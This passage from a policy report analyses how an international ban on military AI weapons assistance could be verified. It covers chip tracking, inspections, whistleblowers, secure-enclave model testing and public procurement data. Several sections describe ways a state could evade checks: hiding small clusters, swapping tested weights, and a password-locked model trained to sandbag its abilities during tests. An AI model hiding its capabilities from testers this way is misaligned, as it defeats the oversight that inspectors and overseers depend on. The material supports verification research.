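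All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise could help confirm a suspicion, even about an underground site, but they have to be nearby. Military bases make the search harder because they often have their own power supply, large cooling plants and closed airspace for reasons unrelated to AI.

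### The six-layer proposal

The most detailed plan for combining such checks comes from Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that draws on 18 expert interviews. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways, or "layers", of doing this:

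1. Security features built into AI chips log what the chips do, so that inspectors can analyse the logs without seeing the underlying secrets.
2. Taps on the cables between chips record the data they exchange, and inspectors look for differences from the declared work.
3. Sensors measure quantities such as power use, while separate trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work to see whether the results and the total match.
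4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations confidentially.
5. Inspectors interview staff and compare their accounts.
6. National intelligence agencies gather information by their own means.

The technical layers still need years of development, and some older chips might have to be replaced. Governments could start on the last three layers now, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The plan uses satellite images only as a supplement.

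Even with six layers of verification, a state that wants to cheat will exploit whatever the inspectors cover worst. For undeclared models, that is probably a hidden site, because inspectors can attach taps and sensors only to machines they know about. Security features move with the chip, but they help only if the chip has them and someone checks what it has been doing.

The plan is also meant for thousands of chips running for months. Baker and colleagues warn that smaller uses could fall within the sensors' margin of error and would involve so few people that the personnel checks would probably be unreliable. They mention limits on military models as a possible rule, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. The focus on large-scale use is reasonable for a plan about the most advanced AI, but it is a serious limitation for a ban on weapons assistance, because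 helping a few specialists with one kind of weapon is a narrow application.

### A weapons-related model on eight chips

Suppose Marova's defence ministry downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens of secret text. That is a lot of text, about 12 times as much as the Army publications behind TRACLM. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these go into predicting the token, and the other four into working out how to change the weights. The total is

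$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times 10^{9} = 4.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

An H100 can in theory perform 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice it spends some of its time waiting for data, so assume $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, or about 40% of the maximum. With eight chips, the job takes

$$\frac{4.2 \times 10^{20}}{8 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} \approx 131{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

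which is about 36 hours. (Memory could be a tighter limit than speed. Adjusting every weight of a model this size usually takes more memory than eight H100s have, so the ministry might need a second server or might train only an adapter.)

Eight H100s fit in one server, which draws about as much power as three or four electric kettles, so no satellite could pick it out. Chip records wouldn't help much either, because even if investigators traced 99.99% of the world's 20.2 million advanced chips, the remaining 2,000 or so would fill about 250 such servers. A ministry may not need hidden chips if it can fit the job in among the other work on its declared ones.

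The run is also far below the limits that governments and researchers have proposed or used for AI training:

| Rule | Threshold in operations | Multiple of Marova's run |
|---|---|---|
| Draft agreement of November 2025: report the training run and get approval | $10^{22}$ | 24 |
| Same draft: ban on larger runs that train an existing model further | $10^{23}$ | 240 |
| Same draft: ban on larger training runs of any kind | $10^{24}$ | 2,400 |
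| US executive order of 2023: report the model to the government | $10^{26}$ | 240,000 |

President Biden issued the executive order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). California's SB 53 uses the same number.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does set a separate limit on later training. It defines training to include fine-tuning, and it treats any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as "post-training", with a ceiling of $10^{23}$ operations. The drafters reasoned that nobody can recall models whose weights are already public, but that states can still prevent large modifications to them. Marova's modification is far below that ceiling. If the ministry repeated it every month for a year, the 12 runs would total about $5 \times 10^{21}$ operations, half the amount at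 which a single run has to be reported.

Marova would not have to declare the chips either, because the draft covers only clusters with more than 16 H100 equivalents. So the ministry could build its model without breaking any of the draft's limits on computing, and better satellites or more inspectors would make no difference.

Limiting the amount of computing is sensible for the draft's purpose, which is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. According to the draft, models trained with $10^{22}$ operations have so far seemed harmless. But a fine-tuned model keeps the abilities it gained from someone else's earlier training, and a threshold that counts only the fine-tuning misses nearly all the computing behind the finished model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its 70-billion-parameter version took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, 15,000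 times as many as Marova's run.

SB 53 avoids this by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning to the original training total. A treaty could do the same, but it would have to cover everyone who adapts a large open model, including hospitals and small software firms. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch Marova's run would have a similar effect. No training threshold would catch a ministry that connects an unchanged model to a secret archive, because the ministry trains nothing. It would also need little hardware, since a 70-billion-parameter model can run on two or three H100s.

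A ban on weapons assistance would work better if the duty to declare a model depended on its training data, tools and purpose, but outsiders cannot see any of these.

Outside detection would still restrict what a government could do in secret. Training a frontier model from scratch takes a large site, and so does running thousands of copies at once to attack networks around the world. If the other parties watched large sites and chip sales closely, Marova might be able to hide a small team's specialised assistant but would struggle to hide an operation on that scale. Detection may become harder, however. Scher and colleagues cite research that found the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year.

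### Inspections of suspect sites

If a government suspects that another is hiding a model, it can ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site that the host may not have declared. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Inspectors could watch the site in the meantime and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

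Under the draft, an inspection requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own defence ministry. The inspected state must also approve the individual inspectors. The two powers may not sign without these terms, but the terms make the procedure weakest against the states with the most advanced military AI.

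Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection has no right to refuse it. Yet no member has ever requested one, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Part of the reason may be that an accuser risks failing publicly and perhaps exposing an intelligence source. Both risks would be greater with AI. Inspectors can recognise a large data centre as soon as they enter it, but at a military base they might be looking for one server among hundreds, and the host could easily delete a file within 24 hours.

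Challenge inspections would therefore be most useful when someone has already told the inspectors which building and machine to search and, preferably, which file to look for.

### Intelligence on secret projects

Scher examined 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research and concluded that secret data centres would be the hardest problem. The restrictions cover research that makes AI more capable, not weapons assistance, but the hardware involved is similar. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new techniques used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher calls clusters of this size effectively undetectable, because no known method could reliably find them all.

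Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the best ways to find covert projects. Intelligence agencies would start with the people and organisations most likely to be involved, then look at their communications, hiring and chip rentals. They could also search for projects that nobody suspects yet, as they have for secret weapons programmes. Scher thinks AI projects would be harder to find than weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only inputs with much of a physical footprint and a project may need few of them.

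Knowing where to look for a defence ministry's undeclared models is fairly easy, because foreign agencies already watch the relevant ministries, laboratories and cyber units. A stolen document or an intercepted message might reveal a model that satellites could not detect. But the agency that finds it may not want to reveal how, and governments that distrust the accuser will have little reason to accept its word. A treaty body could use such a tip to choose where to inspect, but the tip would be a poor basis for a public verdict.

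Projects may also come to need fewer people. Scher points out that secret AI research currently takes both experts and computing power, but that computing power alone may be enough once AI can do the research. Similarly, a ministry that has an AI agent prepare its data and run the fine-tuning needs fewer staff, so fewer people could reveal the project.

### Whistleblowers and secrecy law

Whistleblowers can report what inspectors cannot see, such as a model's purpose or the existence of a second copy. Secret programmes have leaked before, as three American germ projects did in 2001.

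But secret programmes select their staff for discretion and punish those who talk. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper details of its weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

American law gives defence whistleblowers some protection, although how much is uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse examined the rules that would apply to a secret government project to build highly advanced AI. A 2013 law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", which is hard to prove for AI because experts disagree about how likely the dangers are. An undeclared model might not qualify, although contractors may be able to rely on other grounds, such as a breach of law connected with the contract. Some agencies, including the Department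 of Energy, also have "dissent channels" through which staff can object to a policy or a safety decision, but it is untested whether whistleblower law protects people who use them. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that Congress settle this, and that a reasonable belief in the danger should be enough for protection.

These protections cover people who report to their own government. An American engineer who told a treaty body or a foreign government about a classified model could be prosecuted for espionage, or under the Atomic Energy Act if the information was Restricted Data. An engineer could lawfully report an undeclared model to an inspector general, but the other parties to the treaty might never hear of it.

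The draft agreement would cancel secrecy clauses in contracts, forbid governments from prosecuting or imprisoning people who report violations in good faith, and require the parties to offer them and their families asylum. To comply, each state would have to write an exception into its own secrecy laws. Scher and colleagues suggest that states could also pay for good information, but acknowledge that this might look like paying citizens to betray their country. Scher cites the US financial regulator as a precedent. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty would need another source of money, because a ministry that hides a model would not pay a fine.

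A narrower exception would have a better chance. The law could let staff tell the treaty body only what the state has to declare about a model, such as its existence and purpose. Staff would then reveal nothing that the state had a right to withhold from that body. Governments would still worry that staff might disclose too much or report lawful work by mistake, so the treaty body would need a small office with security clearance to receive the reports.

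That office would also have to answer questions about whether a particular model has been declared. An engineer in Marova's defence ministry may know everything about the model on the classified network but not whether the foreign ministry declared it, since the declaration is confidential. Without a safe way to ask, an engineer who is willing to report a violation may not realise that there is one.

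## Inspecting a classified model without exposing its secrets

Suppose Marova declares the model on its defence ministry's classified network. The other parties still have a legitimate need to check that the declaration is true. This conflicts with the ministry's legitimate need to protect the intrusion records it used as training data and the flaws the model has found in the ministry's systems.

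### Why states refuse inspections

States rarely agree to limit weapons, even though doing so would save them a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse inspections because the access that proves compliance can also show a rival where to strike. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but they point out that a state could remove this fear by letting inspectors in. For an agreement to work, inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance without giving their own side a large military advantage, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

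In their mathematical model, one state may arm in secret while another watches. In each period the secret effort succeeds with probability $\lambda$, and success becomes known at once. If it hasn't succeeded yet, monitoring detects it with probability $\tau$. The chance that cheating comes to light in that period is

$$\lambda + \tau(1 - \lambda)$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1. If spies and satellites alone give a $\tau$ of 0.2, the chance is 0.28. If inspectors raise $\tau$ to 0.8, the chance rises to 0.82, which is a much better deterrent. But the inspectors may also learn things that would help their government in a war, and if that advantage is large enough, the inspected state is better off without the agreement.

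The formula probably understates how much access the other parties would need to detect a violation involving AI. Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state will reveal its success because it wants its rivals to see its strength. But a ministry whose model finds unknown software flaws would want to keep them secret, since its rivals would otherwise repair them. Detection would then depend on monitoring alone.

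Inspections went badly in Iraq in the 1990s. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him while inspectors searched for banned weapons. To be thorough, the inspectors had to enter his palaces and question the security office that both protected him and had hidden the weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed them mainly at such sites. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq was protecting the regime. If Marova turned inspectors away from its ministry, that would likewise be weak evidence of a banned model.

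A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen. A ministry with a mediocre model might refuse a test for the same reason.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that in AI an improvement on one side of this trade-off can worsen the other. Better analysis software helps inspectors spot violations, but it also lets them infer more from harmless data. A state that fears such inferences hands over less. The other parties are then less sure that it complies and ask for more access, which makes the state even warier. The state also has to worry about what future software could extract from data its rivals have stored.

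Even sealed fingerprints of a model's weights could leak information through the timing of their registration. If Marova registers each new version on the day it is trained, a jump from monthly to daily updates might show that its cyber unit is preparing an operation. Marova could register its versions in one batch a month, but then inspectors would learn of changes later.

Better technology doesn't settle how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides failed to agree on a full ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) similarly concludes from nuclear history that good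 verification avoids worst-case thinking.

Daley's argument is about a US-China agreement to monitor large training runs, and it gives no example of an AI deal that better monitoring ruined. The reasoning seems to apply to inspections of finished models too, where inspectors are closer to the secrets. But better monitoring doesn't have to ruin a deal. Daley proposes that monitoring should be "filterable", meaning that the evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected state can check what was collected, kept and disclosed. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. Nuclear inspectors have done something similar with much simpler objects.

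### The SS-20 and the SS-25

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, including the Soviet SS-20, but permitted the longer-range SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call the two externally identical, while Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* mentions only an identical first stage. Either way, inspectors could not be sure which missile a sealed launch canister held.

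The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants on those terms, so the negotiators agreed on narrower inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States devised a sensor for a single missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors also used a neutron detector to distinguish the SS-20, which carried three warheads, from the SS-25, which carried one, because the neutrons coming through the canister formed different patterns. Both sides signed knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

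Checking a warhead itself is harder, because a detailed measurement of its radiation would reveal parts of the design. The proposed solution is an information barrier. A detector sends its reading to a computer in a sealed box, which compares the reading with an agreed reference and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. The inspector has to trust that the box doesn't always show green, and the host has to trust that it doesn't secretly store the reading. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002 but never put them into service.

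*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cites a 2016 method by Sébastien Philippe and others for checking that a nuclear warhead is genuine without recording the secret. Suppose a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to a detector. The host secretly loads the detector with 700 counts in advance, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000 and a fake brings it to some other number. The inspector learns whether the total is right but not that the warhead contributed 300.

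AI inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron detectors used to check nuclear warheads. Fujimoto and Benz note that methods for reading a model's internal workings are too immature to give evidence that all experts would accept. Two models of the same size take up the same disk space and draw about the same power even if only one refuses to explain nerve agents, so someone has to question them to tell them apart.

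### Five levels of access

Marova could offer anything from a line in a declaration to a full copy of the model:

| What Marova allows | What it proves | What it leaks | How Marova could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration that the model exists | That Marova admits to having a model | Which ministry works on the subject | Describe the model falsely |
| Sealed fingerprint of the weights | That a file shown later is the registered one | Dates of updates, and perhaps their number | Register one file and use another |
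| Managed access to the site | That the declared machines are there and wired as described | Layout, equipment and staff | Move the file, or use another room |
| Agreed tests in a secure enclave | That the tested file passed those tests | One result per test | Tamper with the hardware, or train the model to hide its abilities |
| Full access to the weights | Most of what that copy can do | Everything in the weights | Keep a different copy elsewhere |

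The first two levels place little burden on Marova, so a treaty could reasonably require them for every model. Their main use is to commit Marova to a specific file before anyone tests it. They provide no evidence about whether the model helps with weapons.

Managed access means inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. Inspectors can still test a floor swab for chemicals without seeing what is on the computers. But when they are inspecting an AI model, logging off the computers hides the model itself. Managed access is therefore most useful for checking the hardware: how many chips there are, which cables leave the room, and whether anyone has opened a sealed machine.

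Harack and colleagues sensibly suggest that states keep AI chips away from advanced weapons to limit what such visits reveal, since an inspector can learn far more from walking past a weapon than past racks of chips. A ministry that puts its servers in a plain building outside the base could admit inspectors at far less risk, but it would have to plan this before it had anything to declare.

Full access would let testers look inside the model and train it further to see whether hidden abilities emerge, but it would also give them a working copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no company that has given outside testers the weights of a frontier model just to let them keep their questions secret. Defence ministries would be even less willing, and handing over a model trained on warhead data could itself spread weapons knowledge. Full access is realistic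 only between close allies or for models with no secrets in them.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer whose contents stay encrypted in memory, so that even the people who operate the machine can't read them. It would do for a model roughly what an information barrier does for a warhead. A treaty test could go like this:

1. Marova and the inspectors agree on the software that will run the test, and both examine its code.
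2. The enclave starts, and the chip signs hashes of all the software loaded, using a key that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides compare these hashes with the ones they expect.
3. Marova sends in the encrypted weights, and the inspectors send in their encrypted questions.
4. The software checks the weights against the registered fingerprint.
5. It runs the questions, grades the answers, releases "pass" or "fail" and deletes the rest.

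Trask and colleagues, most of them at Google or the non-profit OpenMined, tried most of this in a pilot published in November 2026. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind, in an enclave with one Nvidia H100 chip on Google's cloud. The questions came from an unused reserve of the AILuminate benchmark and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks, among other subjects. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied a second private set of questions on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

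They reported that the procedure worked but published no scores, so readers can't tell whether the model was safe. The test still went well beyond the 2024 pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI safety institute, which tested GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, on five rows of a biology dataset. The extra computing is apparently not a serious obstacle. Trask and colleagues put it at under 5%, citing Nvidia's figures. Legal agreements and code review took more effort.

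The 2026 pilot also fell short of what rival states would need. Google's engineers couldn't rebuild the model entirely from open-source parts, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google owned the model and the servers, and its own services signed and verified the report on what software was running, so AVERI's protection against Google partly depended on trusting Google. This is acceptable between partners, but a defence ministry that owned the model, the servers and the verification service could fake the whole test.

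AVERI's staff also saw the model's answers, which for a weapons model could contain the secrets the enclave is meant to protect, so the grading would have to happen inside the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tested a related arrangement, in which a model on a single H100 handled private questions from several parties. It used public datasets, one of them with 250 documents and 1,250 questions. None of these trials involved a classified model or network.

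Model size should be less of a problem for Marova than for a leading AI company. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models with trillions of parameters will need enclaves spread across many machines, but a model of the size Marova might fine-tune needs only a few chips.

The greater difficulty is that enclaves protect two users from the computer's operator only if the operator and the chip maker don't collude. A company renting a server can reasonably assume they won't, but that assumption is poor if the United States is the inspected state, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and Harack and colleagues argue that a great power with unrestricted physical access to a machine could defeat any controls built into it.

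Neither the ministry nor the inspectors can safely rely on an enclave housed in the other's building. A jointly guarded room in a neutral country would be better, using chips chosen at random from a larger batch, with the rest taken apart. Harack and colleagues also recommend running independent checks in parallel. If a cheater has a 20% chance of beating the enclave and a 5% chance of beating the cameras and seals around it, the chance of beating both is 1%. This calculation doesn't hold if one corrupt guard could defeat both, because the checks would not be independent.

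### Are the tested weights the ones in use?

Marova could test a harmless version of its model and run another on the classified network. A matching fingerprint rules out a swap at the time of the test, but Marova could still switch models afterwards.

The ministry would therefore need to prove what its working machines are running. If their chips have the same security features as the enclave, they can sign a hash of the loaded weights, which inspectors can compare with the hash of the tested file. Harack and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, a tamper-proof record showing that only certain identified models have ever been in a machine's memory. This would also reveal a model that staff had briefly loaded and then deleted. Both methods depend on the ministry's hardware being trustworthy, and the hash would need to cover adapters, tools and filters as well as the weights.

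Inspectors could instead check the answers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the cables of a computing cluster that records its traffic as evidence for later checks. A trusted machine could then repeat some of the recorded requests with the registered model, using the same random settings, and see whether the answers match. If the ministry used a different model for a fraction $f$ of its requests and the machine repeated $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one mismatch would be

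$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

Repeating 300 requests catches a model used for 1% of the work about 95% of the time, but one used for 0.1% only about 26% of the time. A small weapons team might need only a few dozen answers, so the sample would have to be large. Repeating requests exactly is also technically difficult, and the method can't catch requests sent to a machine without a recording device.

The recorded requests would themselves be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that a treaty could delay checking them for an agreed period, until the information is less sensitive. A six-month delay might suit a cyber unit if the software flaws it exploits are repaired by then, but it would not protect warhead designs, which stay secret for decades.

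### Who may see the questions?

Inspectors want to keep their questions secret, because a ministry that knew them could train its model to fail only those questions. Questions can also leak unintentionally. Trask and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 models that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of them.

But the ministry has good reason to want to see the questions. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test of whether a military model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern. The result would reveal a lot about what the model's owner can see on a battlefield, but nothing about weapons assistance. Reducing every result to pass or fail limits this kind of spying but doesn't end it. Twenty pass-or-fail results can in principle distinguish $2^{20}$, or about a million, possibilities, so a treaty should limit the number of tests and fix their subjects in advance.

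*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would assure both sides that only the final result is released. This protects the wording of the questions and the model's weights, but the result itself may be what the ministry needs to keep secret. Somebody has to judge whether the questions are fair. Experts from a neutral state could read them on the ministry's behalf, but Coe and Vaynman warn that such third parties work only if both sides trust them. The CIA has infiltrated inspection teams before, in Iraq. The ministry could also have a right to refuse individual questions, but if it refused every question about nerve agents, the other parties would suspect that the model could help make them.

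Secret questions also fail against a model trained to hide its abilities. Harack and colleagues describe one that performs poorly unless the request contains a password. It would pass every test in the enclave and have the right fingerprint, but still help ministry staff who used the password. Inspectors might find the password by examining the training code and data, which are often more sensitive than the weights. They could also train a copy of the model further inside the enclave to see whether its performance suddenly jumps, but the absence of a jump would not prove that the model had no hidden abilities.

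Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) argue in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that exchanging test results reveals less about how a model was built than other kinds of disclosure. They add that testers never have time to ask enough questions to find everything a model can do. Even an honest test is therefore incomplete, which makes a fail much stronger evidence than a pass.

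### A model joined to secret data

Testing the weights alone would miss any asset gain from secret data or tools, so the enclave would have to contain the whole system.

That is feasible for Marova's coding model, whose list of software flaws might fit in one file. It would be much harder for something like Terrier, the Los Alamos chatbot, because the laboratory would have to either move its weapons archive into a jointly guarded room or let inspectors test the system in the laboratory's own building, where the hardware is least trustworthy. The archive also changes whenever somebody adds a report, so its fingerprint would soon be out of date.

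Inspectors could instead test the model on a stand-in for the secret archive. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, each side can give the other a mock version of its model or questions to practise on. A ministry could supply an invented archive with the same structure as the real one, and the test would show how well the model finds and combines facts of that kind. No weapons secrets would leave the ministry. However, the test would not show how dangerous the real information is, and the ministry could make the stand-in unrealistically hard to use.

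"Pass" also needs a different meaning for these systems, because some of them may lawfully be dangerous. Marova's coding model writes working attack code for a permitted purpose, so it would always fail a test that prohibits that ability. Inspectors could instead test whether the system matches Marova's declaration by checking that it writes attack code but refuses to help with nerve agents or pathogens, and that only the declared team can log in. A pass would show that Marova had described its system accurately, but not what the team did with the code.

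## Open and closed governments under the same verification rules

An enclave test works the same way in any country, but outsiders know more about some governments than others before the inspectors arrive. Opponents of AI treaties cite this difference as a reason not to sign one with an authoritarian state. A democracy unintentionally reveals a lot about its military AI through company announcements, budget debates and officials who talk to reporters, while an authoritarian state reveals little. So if both accept the same duty to declare their models, the closed state learns more about the other and gains an advantage.

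Suppose Marova is a democracy and its rival, Tolvia, is a dictatorship. Each has ten military models. Foreign analysts have learned of six of Marova's from the press and public contracts, but of only one of Tolvia's. Each government tries to leave five models out of its declaration. Analysts know about all but four of Marova's models, so they will catch at least one of its omissions. Tolvia can omit five of its nine unknown models without contradicting any public information.

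Inspections could reverse the advantage. If inspectors found every model in both countries, Marova would learn of nine Tolvian models it hadn't known about, while Tolvia would learn of only four of Marova's. Tolvia would therefore have more reason to resist thorough inspections. So the asymmetry argument is strong against a treaty that relies on declarations but much weaker against one with thorough inspections. How well the argument applies to the real powers depends on what outsiders can find out about each of them.

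### How outsiders learn about American models

Most public knowledge of American government models comes through five channels:

| Channel | Example | What outsiders learned | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory announcements | OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | The model, the computer and some of the work | Which requests the model refuses |
| Budgets | The Pentagon's 2021 list of AI projects, which staff built from budget documents | Which unclassified projects had money | Classified projects, and AI inside larger programmes |
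| Contracts | The Pentagon's four agreements of July 2025 | The companies, the price ceilings and the broad purposes | Exact versions and daily use |
| Court-ordered releases | The contract papers that The Intercept sued for | Disputed wording about a model that rarely refuses | Everything the government blacked out |
| The press | The NSA's reported use of Mythos | A use that the agency had not announced | Whether the unnamed sources are right |

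A foreign analyst could use these sources to name most of the companies that supply language models to the US military, and a few of the models.

The asymmetry argument also overstates how much of this disclosure was accidental. Los Alamos and NNSA chose to announce o3, presumably to impress Congress, recruits and rivals. Disclosures an agency doesn't choose tend to come later. The CIA's germ-bomblet project, for example, stayed out of the press for four years. An agency that hid a model could use it for years before a reporter found out.

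Still, rivals collect what the United States publishes. Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company, reported that China's military uses open sources to study foreign weapons, facilities and decision-making, and almost certainly exploits other countries' openness.

Some of that openness is now disappearing. After President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence", the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found in November that the leadership page of its redesigned website listed only Cameron Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions had named others. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven programme. An anonymous source told Vincent that its director, Colonel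 Molly Solsbury, no longer held the post.

A missing name matters much less than a missing model, and a reporter partly filled the gap. But inspectors who want to interview staff need to know who is responsible for what. The change also required no new law. In June the administration had already rescinded the memorandum behind the rule that agencies list their high-impact AI in national security systems. American openness seems to depend a good deal on what each administration wants to publish, so neither a treaty partner nor an American who expects leaks to keep the government honest could count on it.

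### Chinese military AI in public documents

China publishes more than the asymmetry argument assumes. Its military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), advertises many contracts online to attract bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have collected thousands of these notices.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 winners, 338 of which had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of these repeat winners reported no state ownership. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, while China’s military spends several hundred billion dollars a year.

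*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a companion study, draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Requests are more informative than awards because they describe what a unit wants, such as software to help commanders choose targets or to detect ships and submarines. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

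These samples are large, but they contain only unclassified documents, so they can't show how many classified requests exist. McFaul and colleagues say their figures almost certainly understate what the PLA buys and may not be representative. In both studies, "AI-related" also covers robots and virtual-reality equipment as well as language models. And a request doesn't prove that the unit received a working system.

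McFaul and Bresnick give more specific evidence on language models in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which describes public notices requesting systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hackers and defenders, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". This is about as close as the notices come to requesting AI assistance with cyberattacks. But armies also train defenders by attacking practice networks, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their data give only a limited view of China's offensive cyber capabilities.

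In another public request, from May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model radar-like and infrared signatures with two language models, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek and a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires states to declare clusters of more than 16 H100 equivalents, so the laboratory could lawfully leave these chips undeclared if it kept them separate from any others. Anyone who had read the procurement notice would still know about them.

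Finding such a notice can require searching through millions of others. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that dozens of documents named DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million over the period. Reuters, in a report carried by BusinessWorld, could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen.

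Academic papers reveal some finished models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Many describe distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

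This is a government-internal model, and its builders published a paper about it. GPT-3.5 was already old by then, and the paper can't show what the unit uses now. Anthropic told Reuters that distilled models may lose the safeguards of the original, so tests of the American model would be a poor guide to the Chinese one.

Two US House committees reported in November 2026 that the PLA has explored using several Chinese companies' models on isolated networks, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The committees also noted that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited the headquarters of Zhipu, an AI developer. Nobody has disclosed what was discussed at the visits, so they are weak evidence of a military model.

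Outsiders therefore know the names of quite a few models that Chinese units wanted or used, but they have nothing comparable to the Los Alamos announcements about o3. China has also published less about its rules. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the United States, Britain and India have each set out principles for military AI, while China has offered only a more general position paper at the UN.

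### Foreign access to Chinese sources

These sources are also becoming harder to reach. In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, cut foreign users off from dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. CNKI holds an estimated 90% or more of the country's scholarly publications, according to Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*. CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid* relays a Wall Street Journal report that American studies based on such sources, including CSET's, helped prompt China's restrictions. Daley's feedback loop seems to have operated here without any treaty, with the state cutting off harmless-looking data after foreigners analysed it well.

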